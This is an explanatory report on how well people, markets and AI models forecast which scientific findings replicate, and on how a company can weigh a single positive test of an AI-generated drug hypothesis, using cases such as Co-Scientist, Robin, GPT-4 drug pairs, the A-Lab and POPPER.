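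Surprising claims seem less likely to hold up, as one would expect if surprise reflects a low prior probability. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also knew how strong the original evidence was.

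### Human forecasts

SCORE collected forecasts from researchers in two ways. In Replication Markets, they answered surveys and traded bets on which results would replicate, and the final prices served as forecasts. In repliCATS, groups estimated the chances of replication, discussed their reasons and estimated again. The Center for Open Science reports that the best measures from the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. Because 49% of SCORE's papers replicated, always predicting failure would have been right about 51% of the time.

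These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because they are the best of many. The *repliCATS-SCORE* data set includes 38 ways of combining a group's judgements into one forecast, and some of them will do well by luck. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports median accuracies of 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. That test used only 37 replications, so the 95% confidence interval around the 73% is about 57% to 85%. But The New York Times (2026) describes a comparison with 132 replications in which experts were also right about three quarters of the time.

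Other markets have done about as well. Altmejd and colleagues count 76 correct predictions out of 104 (73%) in four earlier sets of markets and replications. For the online experiments that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated, market prices had a correlation of 0.51 with the outcomes. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for a simple survey, although the difference could be due to chance.

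The original p-values may already have contained much of what the traders knew. Vu and Faridani compared market prices with forecasts based only on the original test statistics. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The statistical forecasts did better in economics (0.188 compared with 0.226), and the markets did better for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments (0.190 compared with 0.217). In psychology both scored 0.243, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

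Forecasters in laboratory biology have been too optimistic. In the Brazilian project, 70 researchers each predicted the outcomes of 20 experiments that used one of the three methods. Their forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the replication evidence, so they had some idea of which experiments were more reliable. But only 20% of the experiments succeeded, fewer than they had predicted.

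Forecasters did much worse with six mouse experiments from the cancer project. Akst reports in *Preclinical Cancer Studies Not as Reproducible as Thought* that 196 scientists gave an average chance of 75% that the results would be significant again, and none were. If each experiment had a 75% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, all six would fail about once in 4,000 times. At the 12% success rate that the cancer project found for positive effects in animals, all six would fail almost half the time. Forecasting 75% for six failures gives a Brier score of 0.56, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

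The main difference between these cases is probably how well the forecasters knew what share of results in their field usually replicate. By the time SCORE began in 2019, several projects had shown that roughly half of social science results replicate, and about half of SCORE's did. The cancer researchers had no comparable record for mouse experiments. Their six experiments also all had the same outcome, so even forecasters who could tell strong results from weak ones had no chance to show it. The Brazilian coordinators suggest another reason, that people have better intuitions about psychology than about biomedical experiments.

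It is unclear how much expertise helps. The more experienced cancer scientists tended to make better forecasts. But in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), beginners and experienced participants both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them.

### Machine forecasts

Early attempts to automate forecasts looked promising. Altmejd and colleagues trained a statistical model on features such as the p-value, the type of effect and the length of the paper. On results held back from training, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting failure. They then registered predictions for the 21 *Nature* and *Science* experiments before anyone had repeated them, and 71% of these were correct. Always predicting success would have been right 62% of the time, though nobody knew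 in advance that success would be more common. Even a perfect model would make some mistakes, because a replication with 90% power misses one real effect in ten.

Medical Xpress (2023) describes a later model that used the text of more than 14,100 psychology papers to predict how likely their findings were to replicate. It gave experiments lower scores than other kinds of study. These scores are forecasts, and nobody has repeated all those studies to check them.

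SCORE's own machine forecasts were disappointing. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) developed three systems, one of which ran prediction markets with software traders. The systems matched the human experts' judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish results that replicated from results that didn't. One possible reason is that they were designed to predict what experts would say, since few replication outcomes were available. Expert forecasts are imperfect, and a system that only roughly reproduces them may lose the information that made them useful. Adding people may help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) found that markets combining people with trading algorithms mostly did at least as well as the algorithms alone.

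Language models are harder to test fairly because they may have read about a replication during training. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original finding. Other researchers had already repeated all 14 studies, nine of them successfully, so the models could have seen the outcomes. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were right with the share of actual successes that the model found. If replication was the outcome to detect, always predicting success would have scored 78%, so this test is not evidence of forecasting skill.

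Language models have beaten neuroscientists at a related task, telling real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that the researchers checked that the models had not simply memorized the abstracts. But a real abstract can report a false positive, so a model that recognizes what neuroscientists tend to publish may not be able to predict which of those results would replicate.

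The best test so far is a public competition that allowed any automated method, including language models. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams gave probabilities of replication for 132 SCORE claims. The replication outcomes were still unpublished, so no model could have learned them in training. Every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, even though the organizers had supplied hundreds of outcomes from earlier projects to learn from and, where available, p-values for the new claims.

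The organizers then released the first round's outcomes as training data, and all 15 teams in the second round beat the constant forecast. The deadline for that round was in January 2026, before SCORE published its results in April, so leaked answers probably don't explain the improvement. More likely, patterns from the earlier projects didn't apply well to SCORE's wider range of research, and the models needed examples from SCORE.

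The third round partly supports this explanation. It used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only 8 of the 15 teams beat the constant forecast. The models' forecasts still separated strong claims from weak ones, according to the Center for Open Science. Of the claims rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the probabilities were too high, perhaps because the models had learned from rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, while only 46% did in the third. All these comparisons use each team's best set of forecasts, picked after the outcomes were known, so they slightly overstate what a user could expect.

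After the second round, the Center for Open Science wrote that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. The last round opened in April 2026, and newer models may do better.

The table below compares the forecasts with always guessing the more common outcome. The competition's median accuracies come from *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on its first two rounds.

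| Forecast | Replications | Correct | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE markets, median | 37 | 73% | about 51% |
| SCORE groups, median | 37 | 68% | about 51% |
| Statistical model, 2019, held-back results | 131 | about 70% | 57% |
| Statistical model, registered predictions | 21 | 71% | 62% |
| Competition, first round, median | 132 | 51% | 52% |
| Competition, second round, median | 130 | 63% | 55% |

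The 51% for SCORE assumes that the 37 replications succeeded about as often as the whole set.

### Adjusting the starting rate

A forecast changes the odds of replication in the same way that a positive result changes the odds of a hypothesis. Suppose a panel of experts predicts that the drug result will replicate, and such panels correctly forecast 73% of the results that replicate and 73% of those that don't. A favourable forecast is then 0.73 ÷ 0.27 = 2.7 times as likely for a result that will replicate as for one that won't, so it multiplies the odds of replication by 2.7.

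In the cancer project, 54% of positive effects in experiments without animals replicated, so the starting odds are 54 to 46, or 1.17. A favourable forecast would multiply the odds by 2.7, giving 3.2, which is a 76% chance of replication. An unfavourable forecast would divide the odds by 2.7 and lower the chance to 30%. If a machine's forecasts were right 63% of the time, like those of the median model in the competition's second round, a favourable one would raise the chance only to 67%.

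For a positive result in mice, the starting rate would be 12%, and the same favourable forecast from the panel would raise it only to 27%. Always predicting failure would be correct 88% of the time, more often than the panel. The panel's forecasts would still help in choosing between two mouse results, because an unfavourable forecast would lower the chance to 5%.

The 73% comes from social science and is probably too high for a panel judging laboratory biology. The company should also find out whether the panel had already taken the drug experiment's p-value of 0.015 into account. If it had, adjusting the odds for it would count the same evidence twice.

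## AI-generated hypotheses that rest on one experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated a large batch of positive results for AI-generated hypotheses, so a company with such a hypothesis has no replication rate that applies directly to it. The company can look at a few published cases in which an AI system proposed hypotheses and a laboratory tested some of them. To judge a case, it needs to know how many hypotheses the system proposed, who chose which to test, what the assay measured, how many tests were positive, and whether anyone independent repeated them.

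### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents that propose, criticize, rank and revise hypotheses in a tournament loosely modelled on scientific debate. *Nature* published a paper on it in May 2026. One of Co-Scientist's tasks was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells.

A news summary, *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, reports that Google's researchers showed experts the 30 highest-ranked proposals. The experts chose five for laboratory tests, and three of the five drugs (60%) killed leukaemia cells. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. The success rate also depends partly on the experts' selection. If they were good at spotting weak proposals, the full list would have had a lower success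 rate.

The 60% is also hard to judge because the reported counts include no randomly chosen drugs for comparison. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough, so five picked at random might also have produced a hit or two. Google's researchers reported that their candidates worked at concentrations doctors could use in patients, which makes the result more impressive.

Co-Scientist also nominated the compound KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme involved in cells' response to stress. Nobody had tested it against this leukaemia. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. Testing healthy cells as a control makes it less likely that KIRA6 simply poisons every cell. But the 18-fold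 difference comes from the most favourable comparison, and the experiment doesn't show that KIRA6 killed the leukaemia cells by blocking that enzyme.

The Google team presents these results as a first step. Nature Asia describes the effects in cell lines as potentially beneficial and reports the team's warning that the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

The test on liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver that can lead to cirrhosis, compared Co-Scientist's choices with a human's. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for three existing drugs and picked two more himself because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature. His laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of the drugs he picked helped. According to the news summary that gives the leukaemia counts,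 two of Co-Scientist's three significantly reduced fibrosis without being toxic to cells in general. The same summary says that experts chose the three drugs from Co-Scientist's top 15 proposals. If so, human judgement played a larger part than Google DeepMind's account suggests.

The difference between Co-Scientist's two out of three and Peltz's none out of two could be chance. If two of the five drugs work and Co-Scientist has no skill, both would still be among its three drugs 30% of the time. Peltz also used a simple rule to choose his own drugs, and his expertise helped Co-Scientist. He told PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the system's answer came from a single, carefully prepared prompt, which specified the area of biology and the experimental method.

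### An effect that shrank when a person analysed the data

Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms of the disease and chose one to pursue. In patients, cells behind the retina are poor at phagocytosis, the process of swallowing and digesting waste from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve this process.

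A language model then ranked the 30 drugs by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers tested the top five. One of these, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. The two rounds add up to 15 candidates, but the paper's list of drug concentrations includes five more compounds, so the researchers may have tested 20.

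The researchers had designed the ranking to match expert preferences. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. But when the experts saw the same pair of drugs twice, they made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with these experts may therefore be weak evidence of which drugs will work.

The assay measured how brightly the cells glowed after three hours with particles that light up in acid, such as the acid inside a cell that has swallowed them. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which the tested cells swallow in the eye, but the researchers used the particles because they were available. This made the test resemble the disease even less. A drug that made the inside of the cells more acidic might also increase the glow without any extra swallowing, and that error would recur if the experiment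 were repeated.

Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold. A human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The version in *Nature* a year later gives 1.89-fold, as Clinical Laboratory International reports. The drug had an effect by all three estimates, so checking only whether it worked would miss the difference in size. A company relying on Finch would have expected an increase of 650%, when the human analysis supports one of 75%.

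Finch's results can also vary between runs on the same data, so Robin can launch ten analyses and look for a consensus. This reduces random variation but doesn't remove a mistake that most of the analyses share.

Ripasudil's advantage over Y-27632 may come from its higher dose, since the researchers used it at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer incubation.

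At Robin's suggestion, the researchers also measured gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats, was three times as active as in untreated cells, with an adjusted p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-83}$. This practically rules out chance variation among the six samples as an explanation. But the samples all came from one laboratory, and the result doesn't establish whether another laboratory would find the same increase or whether ripasudil has the same effect.

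*Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), a statement on the *Nature* version, reports that the team has since gone beyond its original cell line with a validation in cells taken from human retinas. It also highlights a second drug, KL001, which may improve phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. A test in different cells is more informative than another repeat in the same line, but the same team ran this one, and no independent laboratory appears to have published a repeat by late 2026. Robin's developers stress that its outputs are hypotheses that still need the usual preclinical and clinical validation.

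### Drug pairs with implausible explanations

Ross King's group asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for pairs of affordable drugs that would together kill a common line of breast cancer cells and spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*). GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other conditions. The group tested all 12, so the results measure GPT-4's success rate more directly than the leukaemia results measure Co-Scientist's.

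Each pair received a synergy score, which is positive if the two drugs together do more than the better of them does alone. As in the large replication projects, the success rate depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Pairs that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy at some combination of doses | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Positive score overall | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Score above both positive controls | 3 of 12 | 25% |

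Even the strictest of these is not very demanding. The highest score was 4.83, meaning the pair suppressed the cancer cells by roughly five percentage points more than the better drug alone, averaged over the doses. The positive controls, pairs of established cancer drugs, also scored low. The better one, doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, scored only 1.02. Cyclophosphamide does little until the liver converts it into its active form, so it could hardly have added much in a dish. GPT-4 chose the controls as well as the hypotheses. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues write that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves, though they thought GPT-4 did a fair job.

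Some of GPT-4's explanations make no sense for breast cancer cells in a dish, because they depend on a stomach or kidneys. It proposed that cimetidine would help another drug by reducing stomach acid, and that furosemide, which makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water, would help by reducing sodium reabsorption. The cimetidine pair failed, but the furosemide pair had a slightly positive score of 0.72. That score doesn't support GPT-4's reasoning, because the experiment tested only whether the drugs worked together, not why.

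The group also tested the drugs one at a time, which gives some idea of how easily ordinary drugs harm cells. At doses up to 25 micromolar, 12 of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's pairs were toxic to the cancer cells and 11 were toxic to the non-cancerous ones. Without the highest dose, the numbers fell to six and eight. GPT-4 picked these drugs for their possible effect on cancer cells, so they are not a random sample. Still, none is a cancer drug, and the high rate of toxicity is a reason to want a comparison group before giving much weight to the finding that three of five drugs killed leukaemia cells.

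The group then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs. Three of the four it proposed had positive scores, compared with five of 12 in the first round. If the summary had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the second round's favour would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. All four pairs also consisted of drugs that had already shown selectivity for the cancer cells, so proposing them took little insight.

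In the second round, the group also retested three of the five pairs with positive scores, and all three were positive again. This is better evidence than there is in most of these cases, but the group used the same laboratory and the same method for the repeats. It also did not retest the pair with the highest score, itraconazole with atenolol.

### A dispute over what a robot laboratory made

A hypothesis can also be a prediction that a material is stable enough to make. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tests such predictions by mixing powders, heating them and identifying the product. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation. The targets were compounds that computer calculations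 had predicted to be stable.

The A-Lab identifies a product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares the measured pattern with the one the target should produce. Similar arrangements can produce very similar patterns, so telling them apart takes careful analysis.

Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the reported products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They objected mainly that automated analysis of diffraction patterns is not yet reliable and that the predictions did not account for disorder. In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were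 probably known disordered materials.

People found the problem by analysing the patterns differently. Repeating the A-Lab's experiments would not have revealed it, because the same recipe would probably have given the same powder, and the same software would have interpreted its pattern the same way.

The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) later published *Author Correction*, which acknowledges concerns about whether diffraction had identified the compounds unambiguously and about the claims of novelty. According to a summary, Briefly's *Author Correction*, a manual reanalysis of the diffraction patterns confirmed the A-Lab's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. If the number of targets is still 58, the success rate falls from 71% to 62%. The correction also says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.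 The article's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

According to the new analysis, which reviewers checked, the A-Lab made most of what it set out to make. But the claim that attracted attention, that it had discovered 41 new materials, did not hold up. The A-Lab team and its critics still seem to disagree about how much diffraction can prove, since a pattern that fits an ordered compound may fit a disordered one nearly as well.

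### A hypothesis whose answer already existed

In one of Co-Scientist's tests, researchers had already done the experiments before it produced a hypothesis. A team at Imperial College London, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had studied how the same pieces of DNA, which can spread harmful genes, move between very different species of bacteria. The DNA travels in a shell like that of a bacteria-infecting virus, but it cannot make the tail that the virus uses to enter a cell. The team had found that the DNA takes tails from several kinds of virus, each of which can enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist the same question, and it ranked their explanation first.

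This is better evidence for the hypothesis than any of the drug cases offers, because the support came from a long programme of experiments rather than one assay. The researchers had finished those experiments before the AI proposed its idea, so enthusiasm for the idea could not have influenced how they ran or analysed them. The case is weaker evidence about how often Co-Scientist is right, because it concerns a single question, and people who already know the answer may unintentionally put hints into the question.

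How much of the answer Co-Scientist had to work out is also disputed. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same researchers, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés told the magazine that the parts of the answer had been published separately and that Co-Scientist had put them together. The system added the step from taking tails to crossing between species, which is useful but a smaller achievement than solving the problem from scratch.

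The drug hypotheses are open to the same objection. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a commentary for *Nature* on Co-Scientist and Robin, observed that the systems' validated hypotheses largely recombine facts from the literature. According to Clinical Laboratory International, he considers it an open question whether such systems can go further. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the Y-27632 hypothesis to one paper in Robin's literature search, which had shown that the drug improves phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors.

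For a company, a hypothesis built from published facts can be as good as a more original one. Earlier evidence makes it more plausible before the test, and Robin's result with Y-27632 partly replicates an earlier finding. But a system's success with such hypotheses does not reliably predict how it will do when the literature contains no strong hints, or when the published facts it combines are false positives.

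### How many hypotheses laboratories can check

The share of proposals that anyone tested varies widely:

| Case | Proposals | Tested | Positive | Who chose what to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 30 | 5 | 3 | Experts |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 or 15 | 3 | 2 | Co-Scientist, or experts |
| Robin, first round | 30 | 5 | at least 1 | Robin's ranking |
| GPT-4, both rounds | 16 | 16 | 8 | Nobody, all tested |
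| A-Lab | 58 | 58 | 41, later 36 | Nobody, all tested |

The leukaemia row covers only the proposals that the experts saw, and the GPT-4 row counts any positive synergy score.

These success rates are probably higher than a typical user would get. A team whose AI system proposed five drugs that all failed would have had much less reason to write a paper, and *Nature* would have had less reason to publish it. But the models used in these cases are now old. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and the 2025 version of Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current models may well propose better hypotheses, but the assays used to test those hypotheses still have the same faults.

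Proposing hypotheses has also become far faster than testing them. Robin's developers estimate that it cuts the mental work in one cycle of discovery from about 900 human hours to less than two. But the cells in its experiment had to grow until they covered the plate and then be kept for another seven days before anyone could add a drug. Meanwhile, Robin had generated hypotheses for ten other diseases.

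If untested hypotheses pile up, independent repeats become less likely, because a laboratory that repeats someone else's positive result has less time to test its own ideas. But repeating only the positive results would take relatively little work. A second laboratory rechecking the leukaemia hits would have three drugs to test, compared with the 25 proposals that the experts set aside.

Robotic laboratories could speed up the testing, and the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for closer links with them. The A-Lab worked through more than three targets a day. But it did not speed up the checking of what it had made, and people had to go back over the diffraction patterns by hand to correct the count.

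## What one positive test says about an AI-generated hypothesis

A published replication rate, such as the 54% for cancer experiments without animals, may not apply to a company's one positive result for an AI-generated hypothesis. The rate depends on how many of the original hypotheses were true, how good the experiments were and which results reached a journal. All of these may be different for the AI-generated hypothesis.

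The cancer project's results imply a PPV of about 48%, which fits, for example, a prior of 30% and a false-positive rate of about 37%. If only 10% of the AI system's hypotheses are true and the company's laboratory tests them in the same way, the PPV is 19%. With a prior of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it is 87%. The company can't tell from the published rate which of these is closer to its own case.

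A result that the company commissioned itself has not been filtered by publication, so it may be less exaggerated than a published one, but no reviewer has checked it for mistakes.

### The probability after one positive test

Without a replication rate to borrow, the company has to estimate the prior and the quality of the test separately. The table gives the probability that a hypothesis is true after one positive result:

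| Prior | Careful experiment (likelihood ratio 16) | Loose experiment (likelihood ratio 2.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 64% | 19% |
| 30% | 87% | 48% |
| 50% | 94% | 68% |

The ratio of 16 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The ratio of 2.15 raises a prior of 30% to a PPV of 48%.

A positive result from a careful test of a hypothesis with a 10% prior leaves the company about as confident as a positive result from a loose test of one with a 50% prior. So if the company knows only that the test was positive, almost any figure in the table could apply.

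The prior depends partly on the disease and on the source of the hypothesis. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* suggests that priors are very low for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have few well-developed ideas for treatments, and probably higher for haemophilia, whose causes they understand well.

### How often AI-generated hypotheses are true before testing

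Nobody seems to have measured this prior for drugs, but Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured it for claims about machine learning. AI models proposed the claims, for example that one change to a network helps more when another part of the network has a certain form. The researchers then checked each claim against two public tables that record how well thousands of small neural networks perform.

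OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 69% of the time on one table and 90% on the other, while random claims would have been right 11% and 14% of the time. Current models can do far better than guessing on subjects their training data covers well. But that data includes a great deal about neural networks, possibly including these tables, which date from 2020 and 2021. Less is known about what an untested drug does to a particular tumour, so the prior for a hypothesis about its effect is probably much lower.

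The prior also depends on how the system picks its hypotheses. Yang and Shi had an AI model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for generating claims so that an AI judge would score the claims higher on novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. On one of the tables, the remaining claims were also less accurate than ordinary claims of the same kind.

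Yang and Shi tested only one set of instructions optimized this way, so the drop may not be typical. Still, hypotheses often seem obvious because good evidence supports them, so a system that avoids obvious ideas will tend to propose less probable ones. The company should find out whether its system ranked hypotheses by novelty.

AI-generated ideas can also look better before they are carried out than after. In a study reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out 43 ideas for computing projects, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts, spending about 100 hours on each. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the scores. Before the work began, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Once the projects were finished, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78.

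The final difference was not significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. The change in scores is more informative. The AI ideas' scores fell by almost two points while the human ideas' scores barely fell, which suggests that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas. Good writing may have contributed to this. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an evaluation of the AI system Kosmos, warns that fluent text can be mistaken for careful reasoning.

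Another weakness comes from the models' training data. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the scientific literature leaves out most failed experiments. A model may therefore propose an idea that several laboratories have already tried and dropped without publishing. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did.

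Asking another AI model to remove the weak hypotheses may not help much. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) describes generating plausible hypotheses as largely solved and deciding which are correct as the harder problem. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that AI models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The ratings of AI judges given the same task correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, at 0.35 or less. The scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard, though, because the scientists rated hypotheses similar to their own as more likely to be true.

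Bao and colleagues also found that all 26 models they tested predicted "no effect" even less often than scientists, who rarely predict it themselves. Almost every hypothesis on an AI-generated list will therefore be a prediction that something works.

### What changes when an AI system proposes the hypothesis

An AI system normally states its hypothesis before the experiment, so nobody can create a false positive by inventing the hypothesis afterwards to fit the data. But the laboratory can still create one by choosing among outcomes and analyses after seeing the results, unless it specifies both in advance, as researchers running large heart trials eventually had to do.

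Software can also make it easier to keep a complete record. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which AI agents record each hypothesis and whether the evidence supported or refuted it. In one example, an agent gave a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, then lowered this to 14% after testing it. More capable models were better at following each hypothesis through to a verdict. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where researchers would register all AI-generated hypotheses.

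Complete records are especially important because AI systems can propose so many hypotheses. If a laboratory tests 30 false hypotheses with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one positive result is 79%. If a company hears only about a positive result, it will look like an ordinary single confirmation.

If the company can see all 30 results, it can use them to estimate the prior. Let $h$ be the share of tests that were positive. With $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate and $1-\beta$ for power, the estimated prior is

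$$\pi = \frac{h - \alpha}{(1-\beta) - \alpha}$$

With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 10 positive results out of 30 imply a prior of about 38%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 64%. If only one of the 30 results is positive, the company should assume a low prior, because that is no more than one would expect if every hypothesis were false.

The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed false-positive rate. A laboratory can check for an obvious problem by testing randomly chosen drugs the same way, without telling the people who measure the results which drugs are which. If the random drugs test positive as often as the AI system's choices, the system's hit rate is no evidence that it can pick good drugs.

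A long list of candidates also encourages laboratories to use quick, convenient assays, like the one Robin's developers chose. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI-driven science tends to favour what is easy to measure, even when something else matters more. A convenient assay can be a good one, but if it measures a poor substitute for the real effect, the same error will affect many candidates.

Different AI systems may also repeat each other's mistakes. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers were similar in meaning. Bao and colleagues found more variety among reasoning models than among ordinary chat models, so the problem may depend on the model. Either way, if three systems propose the same drug, the company shouldn't count this as three independent reasons to believe it works.

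### What a further test adds

Two independent positive results with a likelihood ratio of 16 each raise the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 97%, or from 1% to 72%. Positive results from two loose experiments, with a ratio of 2.15 each, raise it from 10% to only 34%, even if their errors are independent. If the company follows a loose experiment with a careful one and both are positive, the probability rises from 10% to 79%. The company would therefore benefit from finding out how the first laboratory chose its analysis before it pays for a second test of the same kind.

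A stricter significance threshold is the easiest way to guard against chance results. If the drug's true effect is 0.80 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 26 samples per group for 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 44 at a threshold of 0.005. With the stricter threshold, the likelihood ratio becomes 160, so a positive result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 95%.

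Two separate experiments with 26 samples per group would use slightly more samples in total and reach 97%. But if the drug works, the chance that both will be positive is only 64%, compared with 80% for the single larger experiment. If chance were the only source of error, one large experiment with a strict threshold would usually be the better choice.

The stricter threshold also gives some protection against selective analysis. With nine independent chances to get a positive result, the false-positive rate is 37% at a threshold of 0.05 and about 4% at 0.005. It does nothing about a mislabelled drug or an assay that measures the wrong thing. The options compare as follows:

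| Further step | Main extra cost | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.005 in one experiment | About 70% more samples | Most chance results and some selective analysis | Laboratory mistakes, assay faults |
| Second laboratory, same assay | A full repeat and a shared protocol | Chance results and most mistakes specific to the first laboratory | Assay faults |
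| Different assay, same laboratory | Setting up and checking another method | Chance results and faults that only the first assay has | Mistakes the laboratory makes in both |
| Different assay, second laboratory | Both of the above | Chance results, laboratory mistakes and faults that only the first assay has | Faults of the model system |

Costs vary too much to rank experiments in general. A different assay may be cheap if the laboratory runs it routinely and expensive if someone has to develop it. Whatever it costs, a second experiment removes selective analysis only if the laboratory fixes its plan in advance.

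For the tumour drug, the most informative single test to add would probably be a microscope count of living cells, done in a second laboratory. But if the count showed no effect, the company wouldn't know whether the different laboratory or the different assay was the reason. Running both assays in the second laboratory would help to settle that.

### Controlling errors over a series of AI-designed tests

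An AI system can also design the further tests, but if it keeps testing until a result is positive, it will eventually confirm almost anything. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system designed to prevent this. One AI agent works out something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. Another agent checks that the test is relevant, and a third runs it and reports a p-value.

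POPPER then converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is false. The formula is

$$e = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false-positive rate the user will tolerate. For a limit of 10%, the product has to reach 10.

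This works even though POPPER decides after each test whether to continue. If the hypothesis is false, the product still averages at most 1 whenever POPPER stops, so it reaches 10 at most one time in ten. An unsuccessful test lowers the product, so later tests have to raise it further to reach 10.

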